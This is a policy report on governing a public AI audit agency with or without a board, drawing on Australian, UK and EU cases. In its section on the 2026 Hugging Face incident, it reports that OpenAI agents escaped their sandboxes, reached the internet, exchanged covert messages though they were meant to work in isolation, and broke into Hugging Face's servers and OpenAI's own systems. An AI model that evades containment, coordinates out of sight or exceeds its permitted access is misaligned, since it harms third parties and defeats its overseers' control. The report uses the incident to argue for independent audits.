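# Governing a publicly funded AI oversight agency without a board

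## What is a public agency without a board, and why consider one for auditing AI developers?

A public agency without a board is a government body in which a single official, or a ministry itself, holds the powers that a board of appointed members would otherwise hold. The form is common. In the United States, one commissioner heads the Food and Drug Administration and one administrator heads the Environmental Protection Agency, with no board between them and the government. Since 2023, several governments have also chosen this form for new bodies that test or oversee artificial intelligence. An agency that goes inside AI companies to check whether their safety claims are true would go further than these bodies do, and its designers would have to decide early whether to give it a board.

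### What an AI audit checks

The companies concerned are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A company counts as a developer if it trains such a system from scratch or significantly extends one, for instance by training it further. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model does not count. The group is small, and its membership can change as companies catch up or fall behind.

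In an AI audit, outsiders use non-public information to check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and its practices are adequate. The work consists of verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluation, which measures the company's systems and practices against a standard. Suppose a developer says that it keeps its experimental models off the internet while testing them. An auditor would have to read network records, talk to the engineers who built the test environment, and perhaps run the tests again, because using the developer's chatbot would not reveal whether the claim is true.

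Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI developers to cover deliberate misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour by those systems, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

Developers test their own models, often at considerable expense, but Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for outside checks as well. Close-knit teams develop blind spots, and the company that wants to release a model on a certain date also judges whether it is safe enough, which puts pressure on its safety staff to sign off early. Some evidence suggests that outsiders help. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them. These points support outside checks in general,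 but they do not yet show that the state should do the checking. Brundage and colleagues themselves prefer private auditors overseen by a supervisory body, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise and agility.

What a state can add is legal power, and an incident in the summer of 2026 showed what happens without it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI ran them in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers meant to contain their actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around those controls, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity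 came from a research model that OpenAI had never released, so a check limited to products on sale would have missed that model.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July, linked its models to the breach on 20 July, and told the public a day later. It could have known more, and sooner, because an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings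 and failed to act on them.

OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to its offices, where they spent a total of six days. They took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, all supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI gave the three investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work. This access taught them things that outsiders could not have learned otherwise.

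OpenAI controlled the terms, though. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked for an analysis of only the events of 7 to 13 July; the investigators list 26 June to 13 July as the dates in scope and say they spent most of their effort on the last week. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of the affair and its plans for preventing another. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the text, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent.

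In a letter, Representative Casar's office objected to "hand-picked investigators" with "six days of supervised access". Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited press reports that OpenAI had dictated the terms. It also said other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The senator asked whether METR and Redwood had received any data about that site.

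The problem is who chose the questions; none of this gives reason to doubt the investigators' honesty. The public might well want to know why nobody acted on the sightings in May and whether the repairs will work, but both questions were out of scope. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that an inquiry that examines models' behaviour but not management's decisions may end up making the company's defence for it. The investigators also had little time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had itself proposed that independent researchers should be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data after a serious incident, and had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

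Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, argue that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to insist on more. As far as they knew, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and does have a board. By November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues listed a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general among the public offices that had since taken an interest. Such offices can demand evidence, but they act after the damage is done, and if Arnold and Llerena are right, they lack the technical staff to fully understand what they receive.

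*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, and that OpenAI backed a provision for mandatory independent verification in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. A company can withdraw a promise, but a statute would bind it even when the findings are unwelcome. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) says that without a statute, developers largely decide for themselves how to evaluate their models, how to disclose incidents and what to tell officials.

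The incident is a strong reason to give auditors access that does not depend on the developer's consent. It is a weaker reason to make those auditors state employees, since a law could give private auditors the same right of entry. Even then, a public office would have to enforce that right and decide what to do when an audit finds a problem, and someone would have to run that office.

### Governing boards, advisory boards and single heads

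Car safety offers a familiar comparison. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes. It is part of the Department of Transportation and is a single-head agency, meaning that its powers belong to one office-holder, the administrator.

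If Congress gave the agency a governing board of nine, the members would jointly hold its legal powers and set its direction by vote. They would supervise a chief executive who ran the laboratory and the staff. A carmaker that disliked a new seat belt standard would have to win over five members, and so would a cabinet secretary who wanted the standard dropped.

An advisory board would change much less. If the administrator asked nine engineers and surgeons to read the draft standard and they all objected in writing, the administrator could still sign it. An advisory board holds none of the agency's powers, and the administrator's signature alone would make the standard binding on carmakers.

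A group's name is a poor guide to whether it governs an agency, because governments also use words like "board", "council" and "committee" for groups that only advise. A group governs an agency if the law treats the group's decisions as the agency's own. In this report, "without a board" means without a governing board, and such an agency may still have any number of advisers.

### Who decides, who instructs, who pays the bill

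Arguments about boards tend to confuse three questions: who decides, who can instruct that person, and who is accountable for the money. An example helps separate them. An AI audit agency has found that a developer's claim about isolating its test models is false, and it is about to publish that finding.

In a single-head agency, the head decides whether to publish. In an agency with a governing board, the board makes that decision or delegates it to an official. In a ministry unit, which is a team inside a government department with no legal existence of its own, the decision legally belongs to the minister or the department, even if a civil servant makes it in practice.

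Whether a politician can tell an agency what to decide does not depend on whether the agency has a board. The minister, meaning the politician responsible for the agency (in the United States a cabinet secretary, in the EU a commissioner), may have the power to issue a ministerial direction, a formal instruction that the agency must follow. The law may also forbid such directions in individual cases. Parliament can give all the agency's powers to one person and bar the minister from instructing that person about any particular company, or it can set up a board of twelve that must follow the minister's instructions.

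Someone also has to explain to parliament whether the public got value for the money spent on the audit's staff time and rented computers. In the British system this is the accounting officer, a named official who answers personally for how an agency spends its money. The accounting officer may be the person who decided to publish, or may sit in the parent ministry. The difference matters because a ministry that controls the money can influence an agency without giving it instructions. An agency head whom no minister may direct is still not very free if the ministry has to approve each new auditor.

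Abolishing the board answers only the question of who decides. A designer still has to answer the other two questions, and much of the disagreement about "independent" agencies comes from people who have answered one and assume that this settles the others.

A public agency can be funded by an appropriation, which is money the legislature grants it from the state budget, or by a levy, which is a compulsory charge on the industry the agency oversees.

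### The AI bodies that already work this way

Four existing or planned bodies have no governing board. The UK's AI Security Institute, which studies and tests advanced AI with more than 100 technical staff, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. The EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, is part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of these models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). New York State is setting up an office for frontier developers inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

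### A shorter line to the minister

A board puts more distance between a government and an agency. When an agency with a board fails, the chief executive can blame the board's strategy, the board can blame the chief executive's management, and the minister can say that the law gave ministers no control over either. Without a board, parliament can question a single agency head and the minister responsible for the agency. Knowing who is responsible matters a lot when an agency might miss a dangerous fault in an AI system.

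Without a board, a minister who wants a finding softened, because the company is a large employer or because the government has staked its reputation on the industry, has to persuade one person rather than nine board members. This pressure need not involve a formal order. In November 2026 AP reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that staff at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre's findings might be altered or muted in deference to the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. AP did not cite any finding that had been changed, but the centre had also stopped publishing its research, so an outsider would have had little chance of noticing a change.

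## What does a board do, and when can a public body do without one?

Standing up to ministers is only one of a governing board's jobs. When an agency has no board, other people have to do the rest, usually as follows.

| The job | With a governing board | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Setting strategy | The board approves the agency's plan and priorities | The head writes the plan, often within aims that the minister sets |
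| Appointing and dismissing the chief executive | The board chooses, sometimes after consulting the minister | The minister, the head of state or the legislature chooses |
| Supervising management | The board questions the chief executive at regular meetings | The parent ministry, state auditors and parliamentary committees do it from outside |
| Pooling judgement | Members argue and vote | Deputies and advisers argue, and the head decides |
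| Standing between the minister and the staff | The chair deals with the minister | The head does so alone |
| Keeping continuity | Members' terms overlap, so the board outlasts any one of them | Deputies and career staff carry on until a new head arrives |

A chief executive and a minister can fairly easily take over a board's work on strategy and appointments, but its supervision is harder to replace. A board can question the chief executive every month, for example about why a third of the auditors have resigned. Officials in the parent ministry could ask the same questions, but they have other agencies to watch, and a ministry that watches one agency closely enough to replace a board will also have many chances to interfere with it.

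Pooled judgement is the job most likely to disappear altogether, and a little arithmetic gives an idea of what it is worth. Suppose an AI audit agency has to decide whether the evidence supports a developer's claim that its test models cannot reach the internet, and suppose a competent head gets such questions right 70% of the time. If nine board members are each right 70% of the time, judge independently and decide by majority, the chance that the board is right is

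$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{9-k}\approx 0.90.$$

This is an instance of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem also implies that majority voting makes decisions worse when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If nine members are each right only 40% of the time, perhaps because none of them understands network security, their majority will be right about 27% of the time. The members also have to judge independently. If all nine rely on the same staff paper and it is wrong, they will probably all be wrong. So a board improves decisions only if its members know the subject and think for themselves. An agency head could get much of the same benefit by listening to a panel of such people, but would not be obliged to listen.

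### Uhrig's test: full power to act

Whether an agency can manage without a board also depends on how much power the government is willing to give away. John Uhrig made this central to his review of Australia's statutory authorities, which are public bodies that parliament creates by law for a particular purpose. Prime Minister John Howard appointed Uhrig, who had chaired the mining company Rio Tinto and the bank Westpac, in November 2002. Uhrig finished in June 2003, and the government published his report 14 months later (Wettenhall, *Parliamentary Oversight of Statutory Authorities*, 2005).

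The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*, the background chapter of a Senate committee's 2006 report on the trade agency Austrade, quotes Uhrig's reasoning at length. He argued that to work, a board must be able to set strategy, supervise the managers, oversee risk, and appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Uhrig called this the "full power to act", and he thought a government should create a governing board only where it could hand over all of that power.

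Uhrig thought a government could do so for a commercial operation, because a board can run a business much as a company board does. Elsewhere, ministers usually keep setting policy and strategy themselves. He thought this was right, because voters can hold ministers responsible, while most board members are neither elected politicians nor public servants. The remaining work is to carry out a set of tasks efficiently, which is a job for managers. He compared the minister to the sole owner of a private company, who keeps the right to direct the managers on the most important matters and so doesn't need an independent board.

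A minister could easily set up a board to run an AI audit agency but still pick the chief executive, approve the yearly plan and decide which developers the auditors will visit. If the auditors then missed a dangerous fault, the minister could blame the board, although the board had little power to prevent the mistake. Under Uhrig's test, the minister should either give up those decisions or abolish the board.

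Uhrig drew two models from this reasoning. Under his "board template", the board has full power to act and answers to the minister for results. Under his "executive management template", there is no board. The head of the agency reports directly to the minister, and the department supports and advises the minister. He recommended the second model for most non-commercial bodies, including regulators.

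Uhrig's second model allows either a chief executive or "one or more commissioners" to lead the agency. Three full-time commissioners who decide cases together would still pool their judgement, and they would be a governing board in the sense used here if the law gave them the agency's powers jointly. Uhrig objected to part-time outsiders sitting between the minister and the managers. That objection gives little reason to prefer one decision-maker to three.

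The finance law he wanted for bodies without boards placed responsibility on a single chief executive, but a board could still advise that person without binding them. Section 24 of Australia's *Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013* now explicitly lets those in charge of bodies that are legally part of the federal government establish advisory boards.

### Austrade loses its board and EFIC keeps one

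The government accepted both templates and told ministers to assess their agencies against them. According to Wettenhall, they had to assess about 170 bodies by March 2006. Well before that deadline, in October 2004, Howard moved six agencies into a new human services portfolio, where they were to lose their own boards and share one advisory board.

Austrade, which helps Australian firms find export markets, had a governing board and its own legal identity. The trade minister, Mark Vaile, found that it mainly delivered services and drew most of its money from the state budget, so it fitted the executive management template. He announced the change in January 2006. Under the bill that followed, a chief executive would replace the board, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3*. Austrade would also lose its separate legal identity, and its staff would come under the ordinary law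 for public servants.

By contrast, the government kept the board of the Export Finance and Insurance Corporation (EFIC) and gave it more power, although EFIC also served exporters and came under the same minister. EFIC is Australia's state-owned export credit agency, which provides insurance and financial services to support exports. Previously, the minister appointed its two most senior managers. Under the amending law (Federal Register of Legislation, 2007), the board appoints the managing director after consulting the minister. The trade minister's *Explanatory Statement, Export Finance and Insurance Corporation Amendment Act 2007* describes the purpose as bringing EFIC closer to Uhrig's board model.

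The difference fits Uhrig's reasoning. A board can decide which risks an insurer should take and then judge the managing director by the results, without a minister's help. A publicly funded export service has no comparable measure of success, and the minister who pays for it will want a say in which industries and countries it concentrates on. Even EFIC's board is not completely free, because it must consult the minister before it appoints the managing director.

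The Senate committee that examined the EFIC bill criticised how little the government had said about the transfer of power, though it did not object to the transfer itself. In the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3* on that bill, the committee says that the official memorandum should have explained why the transfer mattered in light of Uhrig's recommendations, and that the government never explained why it was removing one position from the board. If even the test's supporters did not explain how they had applied it, an outsider would have found it difficult to check whether they had applied it consistently.

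### What Uhrig's critics objected to

Roger Wettenhall, who had studied statutory authorities for about 30 years, thought Uhrig had relied far too much on private companies. Uhrig said openly that he drew on private-sector experience, and he later said that anyone thinking about governance must take the owners' point of view. This works for a company because its owners normally want it to succeed. A minister may not want an agency to succeed if success means an embarrassing finding about a department or a company the government has courted. Wettenhall argues that improper interventions by ministers were as much to blame as poor management for past failures of Australian statutory authorities.

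A partial reply is that Uhrig described the owners as the community, acting through parliament and government, as Halligan and Horrigan point out in *Reforming Corporate Governance in the Australian Federal Public Sector* (2005). On that view, a minister who buried a finding would be failing the owners. But Uhrig's recommendations gave the owner's powers to the minister and included little that would help the community if the minister used them badly.

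The weakest objection concerns the review's origins, because Uhrig's argument about boards does not depend on who asked for it. Ian Holland, a parliamentary official whom Wettenhall quotes, attributed the review to lobbying by businesses tired of energetic regulators such as the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. Allan Fels, who had been one of those regulators, and his biographer Fred Brenchley called the report a business wish-list that ignored capture, in which an agency serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Fels had an obvious interest in defending regulators, and the government rejected the recommendation that would have hit them hardest, a new inspector-general to watch over them.

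Uhrig's sample is a more serious problem. He concentrated on eight bodies, including the tax office, the post office, the central bank and the competition regulator, and the government then applied his two templates to about 170. Austrade was not one of the eight. Halligan and Horrigan note that exceptions become more common as one moves away from bodies that simply deliver services. The central bank, the federal courts, the auditor-general and the universities are all hard to fit into either template. Halligan and Horrigan also warn that too many exceptions would make the templates useless, although allowing none would force very different organisations into the same form.

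Critics also complained that Uhrig had neglected parliament. Howard's announcement, in PM Transcripts (2002), promised consultation with ministers, private sector stakeholders and statutory office-holders. Wettenhall found that Uhrig consulted nobody who represented parliament except ministers. Uhrig also wanted agencies to tell their minister before they contacted parliament. Wettenhall thinks this misunderstands what parliament does when it creates an agency by law. Parliament could have left the task with a department under a minister, so choosing a separate body shows that it wants its own relationship with that body. Wettenhall also thinks parliament should step in when a minister and an agency are in conflict.

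Wettenhall gives one example of parliament doing so. The government wanted to merge several tribunals that review official decisions. Under its bill, ministers would have recommended the members who judged their own departments' decisions, and those departments would have paid for the work. The Senate defeated the bill because a majority thought this would compromise the tribunal's independence. Wettenhall admits that parliament is often less attentive. In his annual report for 1963, the chairman of the ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, lectured members of parliament on the ABC's independence, and several of them mentioned the report in a debate. Wettenhall doubts that such attention is common or that it does much to change ministers' behaviour.

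Finally, the critics thought that Uhrig had underestimated how much independence some agencies need. An ombudsman or human rights commission that does its job will probably annoy the government at times, and Australia's commission had published harsh reports on the government's immigration detention centres. Uhrig assumed that the law already protected such bodies in their daily work. He also argued, in a 2005 speech that Halligan and Horrigan quote, that more independent agencies need stronger governance, because someone has to make sure that they use their power properly. This is a fair point about agencies that misuse their power, but it doesn't address ministers who do the same. Wettenhall's main complaint is that Uhrig worried about only one of these dangers.

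A board does not guarantee protection from political attack. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation had a board when the communications minister, Richard Alston, publicly attacked its reporting of the Iraq war and referred 68 examples of alleged bias to an independent panel. The panel upheld 12 serious cases, which suggests that he had some grounds for complaint.

### Does the test work for a regulator?

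Uhrig treated regulators and service bodies alike, because in both cases ministers set the policy and somebody else carries it out. That reasoning is convincing for a service body such as Austrade. If a trade minister tells it to spend more on Indonesia and less on France, voters can judge that choice, and no exporter has a right to a different one.

A regulator also makes decisions that a minister should not be able to change. Parliament may reasonably let a minister decide that AI audits should concentrate on cyberattacks this year, but it should not let the minister decide whether a particular developer has passed. The developer's competitors and the public are entitled to a finding based on the evidence, and they could not rely on it if they suspected that the minister had written it.

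Uhrig asked whether the government could delegate *full* power. For a regulator, it can often sensibly delegate full power over some decisions but not others. Parliament would give an AI audit agency a narrow task set out in law, which on Uhrig's reasoning counts against a board. The agency would also need complete freedom within that task, which Wettenhall would take as a reason to protect it. These conclusions are compatible, because the law can protect a single head as well as a board. But Uhrig's template does not include that protection, so the law would have to add it.

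Australia removed the board of its Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) in 2003, which left the chief executive alone with the final say. Wettenhall notes that Uhrig approved because the community expected the minister to answer for the regulator's performance. Uhrig had a point, because few people would accept a minister saying after an air crash that aviation safety was the board's responsibility.

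According to FlightGlobal, a Senate committee later examined CASA after concerns about the regulator's performance and recommended bringing back the board to "enhance CASA's governance and accountability". Many of the 61 submissions criticised the reforms CASA began in 2003 as badly planned and badly carried out. A good board might have caught these faults. But CASA began a reorganisation and a rewrite of its rules in the same year it lost its board, so nobody can tell how much of the trouble came from having a single decision-maker. The case does show that reporting directly to the minister does not by itself make a regulator well run.

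Wettenhall mentions an argument for boards that Uhrig ignored. In the decades after the Second World War, some scholars held that a degree of autonomy attracts people who would never have worked with a government department. This may matter for AI audits. A retired head of security at a technology company might give two days a month to a board with real power, but would be less likely to join a ministry full time. An advisory board might attract the same person, although people with good alternatives tend to lose interest in giving advice that nobody has to follow.

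### The UK gives a single-head regulator a board

The UK has done the opposite of what Uhrig recommended. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was a corporation sole, a legal form in which one office-holder holds all of an organisation's powers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 abolished that office and gave its functions to a new Information Commission, whose executive and non-executive members are collectively responsible for decisions. The Commission took over on 30 September 2026, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator's powers and duties stayed the same.

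The ICO already had a management board with a senior independent director, but under the old law only the Commissioner held the powers. Nicola Wood writes in the ICO's *Senior Independent Director's report* that the board's members had long wanted the change. She expected it to make the ICO more robust, with "clearer independent accountability", and to bring it into line with most other UK regulators. Privacy Laws & Business, in *Paul Arnold appointed as CEO of the future Information Commission*, quotes the ICO as expecting more resilience and a more diverse leadership.

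Uhrig and Wood both promised clearer accountability, though they proposed opposite reforms. Uhrig had in mind accountability to the minister, who can immediately see whom to blame when one person runs an agency. Wood does not explain her reasoning, but a board gives a chief executive someone besides the minister to answer to. An agency that audits AI developers needs both kinds of accountability, and a designer who offers only one should say who will provide the other.

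The government also said that a board would make the regulator more independent. Lord Leong, who presented the detailed regulations to the House of Lords in March 2026, argued that spreading responsibilities across a board would ensure this, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026). The claim is plausible where a minister wants to influence a single decision, but less convincing over several years. The secretary of state appoints the non-executive members and the department runs the recruitment of the chair, so a patient government could fill the board with people who share its views. The effect on independence will depend on how members are appointed and removed.

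Events in 2026 supported the reform more strongly than any argument ministers had offered. In February the ICO commissioned an outside investigation into the conduct of the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, who would have chaired the new board under the original plan. In June he temporarily lost his responsibilities (Scroxton, *ICO strips commissioner Edwards of responsibilities in HR inquiry*, 2026). The investigation found a case to answer and concluded that his conduct had fallen short of the standards expected of a public official, according to the ICO (2026), which confirmed his resignation on 19 June.

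When the law gives all of an agency's powers to one person, a complaint about that person is awkward to handle. Staff have to report it to people who work for the head or to an outside ministry, and if the head steps aside, nobody else holds the agency's powers. A governing board can suspend its chief executive and carry on. The ICO managed to investigate its own Commissioner without a board, so the old structure did not make scrutiny impossible. DCMS announced a further review in *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026). The review, led by the barrister Karon Monaghan, will examine how well the old structure worked for staff who raised concerns, as well as the regulator's governance and its relationship with DCMS. Monaghan expects to report in the first quarter of 2027.

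The conversion has been slow. The Act became law in June 2025, and the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 plans for commencement* gave early 2026 as the expected date for the new structure. The government did not name the seven non-executive members until 15 July 2026, when it also opened the search for a chair, according to the ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026). One of the board's first actions was to appoint a deputy chair, Maggie Carver, to cover the vacancy. In late November she was still acting chair, and Paul Arnold was still interim chief executive.

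The time it takes to appoint a board would matter to a government in a hurry to audit AI developers. The UK took 15 months to give a board to a regulator that already had staff, powers and a budget. Finding one suitable head is normally quicker than finding eight or nine suitable board members, so a new agency could start work under a single head while the government looked for a board. But the government might then stop looking, particularly if it found a single head easier to deal with.

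### Comparing one head with several members

None of these reforms fairly tested one structure against the other. CASA changed too much at once, and the Information Commission has existed for only a few months. Uhrig reasoned from what he called first principles and from his experience of companies, and did not compare how well similar agencies performed with and without boards.

An AI audit agency would probably start small, but research on smaller agencies offers limited help. ANZSOG's *The Purpose of Small Statutory Agencies* (2024), from a school of government that serves Australia and New Zealand, describes the research on how to govern such bodies as very limited. Its findings rest largely on interviews with the leaders of 10 agencies in three jurisdictions. These leaders described independence as a matter of degree, which agencies and governments negotiate in practice. That fits the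 Australian experience, in which ministers and agencies kept arguing about their boundaries whatever the law provided. But the study was not designed to compare single heads with boards, and agency leaders are not neutral judges of how much independence they should have.

A better comparison would follow similar regulators for several years before and after some of them gained or lost a board. Researchers could measure how often courts overturned the regulators' decisions, how long those decisions took, and how often findings changed after contact with a minister. The last would be the hardest to measure, because a minister who softens a finding has good reason to leave no record of it.

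## What legal forms put one person in charge?

A government can put one person in charge of AI audits through at least four legal forms, and the choice affects how easily a minister can soften a finding. It can set up a ministry unit, or an executive agency, which is also part of the ministry but has its own chief executive, accounts and targets. Parliament can also create a single-head statutory agency by passing a law that gives powers directly to an office-holder, or a corporation sole by making the office itself a legal person.

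The legal forms differ in where the agency's powers come from, who appoints its head, who employs its staff, whom a company sues if it thinks a finding is wrong, and what it would take to abolish the agency. A head who knows that the minister could close the agency within a few months, without asking parliament, may well think about that before publishing something awkward.

Real public bodies do not fit neatly into four groups. *Read Before Burning* (Gash, Magee and colleagues, 2010), a report for the British think tank the Institute for Government, counted at least 11 types of public body at arm's length from UK ministers and found no consistent reason why a body had one form and not another. An agency's label is therefore less informative than the answers to the five questions.

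### A unit inside the government: the EU AI Office

A ministry unit uses powers that legally belong to the minister or the department. The UK's AI Security Institute is one such unit, but it does not enforce any rules. The EU AI Office enforces rules as part of the European Commission, which is not a typical ministry.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has 27 commissioners, one from each member country, who make decisions jointly. Its civil service is divided into directorates-general, which roughly correspond to ministries. The Commission set up the AI Office through its own *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The Office is part of the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology and follows that department's yearly management plan.

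The decision took effect four weeks later, before the AI Act had become law, because the Commission wanted preparations to start at once. It could move this fast because it needed neither a new law nor a separate budget. The first officials came from the same directorate-general, where some already worked on AI, and an existing EU technology programme paid for the Office's operations.

The decision contains no article about the head of the Office, so it sets no term of office or grounds for dismissal. The head is an ordinary Commission official, whom the Commission can move to another post.

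The Office also has two jobs that could conflict. It investigates possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose AI models, but under its founding decision it must also support faster development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness. An official who finds a serious problem in a European company's model works for an office that is supposed to help such companies succeed. A ministry can have both aims, and somebody in government has to weigh them against each other, but it is debatable whether that should be the people who write the audit findings.

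#### Who takes the decisions

Under its founding decision, the AI Office investigates possible infringements and helps prepare decisions, which the European Commission formally makes. According to *Recital 162* in the AI Act's preamble, the Commission should have the power to supervise the companies that provide these models, to make the best use of expertise at EU level. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats any mention of the Office as a mention of the Commission.

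Press coverage tends to blur the distinction between the EU's AI Office and the European Commission. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists issuing fines among the Office's own powers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) is more precise, describing the Commission as "acting through" the Office. A company that wants to overturn a fine has to sue the Commission in the EU's courts.

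The twenty-seven commissioners decide jointly, as a board would, but a board stands between an agency and the government, and the commissioners are the government. They have concerns besides the evidence about a model. Help Net Security expected the new powers to worsen already tense relations between the Commission and large American AI companies. During a trade dispute, a commissioner could have good reasons to want a fine delayed or dropped, and the Office would have no legal means of insisting on it.

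#### What changed on 2 August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the obligations on providers of general-purpose models, a year after those obligations began to apply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity.

- The Office can demand documents and information, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data.
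- If the documents are not enough, or if the Office's scientific panel raises an alert about a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider has to give access, which can include the source code.
- If the Office finds a breach or a serious risk of large-scale harm, it can require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

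Before an evaluation or a demand for changes, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to deal with the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. The Brussels Times reports that the scientific panel has 60 independent experts and that the Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

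The highest fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Sources disagree on whether this maximum also applies to a company that ignores a request for information. Christoph, writing in May, gave the limit for that as 1% or €7.5 million. The legal news site Mondaq gives it as 3% or €15 million, and says the lower figure comes from a different article of the Act, which covers false information given to national authorities. Mondaq's account is more convincing because it also explains the lower figure.

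These powers would cover much of what an AI auditor needs, but perhaps not all. Mondaq mentions interviews and inspections of company premises only for certain AI systems, such as a chatbot made by the company that also built the underlying model. A written reply from a developer's legal department would be a poor substitute for questioning its engineers.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. Mondaq describes two sets, one covering the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations, and how companies monitor models once they are on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients of this set, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had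 not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

Christoph had argued in May that early, routine requests would show that the Office meant to supervise companies actively rather than wait for something to go wrong. By that measure, it made a good start. But requesting information is the easiest of its powers to use, and Christoph also thought the Office had too few staff for its task. A contested evaluation of a leading model would be a much better test of what the Office can do.

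The Commission could merge the AI Office into another department on its own, by adopting a new decision, and it would keep its powers over AI companies. To remove those powers, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, would have to amend the AI Act. They have amended the Act before, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in July 2026. So a ministry unit can be easy to dissolve even when the powers it uses are well protected.

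### An executive agency: the UK medicines regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines, medical devices and blood products in the UK. It is legally part of the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), although it looks like a separate organisation to a drug company because it has its own chief executive, logo, laboratories and annual report. The *Framework agreement between DHSC and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency* (2024) states that the MHRA has no legal personality and performs the functions of the secretary of state, the minister who heads the department.

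British medicines law gives the power to license drugs to a "licensing authority", which means the secretary of state and Northern Ireland's health minister, or MHRA officials acting on their behalf. The arrangement relies on a principle from the 1943 *Carltona* case, in which a food company challenged an official's order to requisition its factory. The English court held that ministers cannot take every decision personally, so an official's decision counts in law as the minister's. An MHRA scientist's refusal to license a drug is therefore legally the secretary of state's refusal, even if the secretary of state did not know about it.

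The same applies to ordinary business. The MHRA's contract with Parker Air Conditioning for building work at its South Mimms site named the customer as the secretary of state "acting through" the agency (MHRA, 2025). A contractor or drug company with a grievance would therefore sue the secretary of state.

The permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, appoints the chief executive after consulting the minister and the agency's chair. A Civil Service Commissioner chairs the recruitment, an open competition, which gives some protection against a minister who wants to appoint a friend. The staff are civil servants of the department, mostly on ordinary civil service pay.

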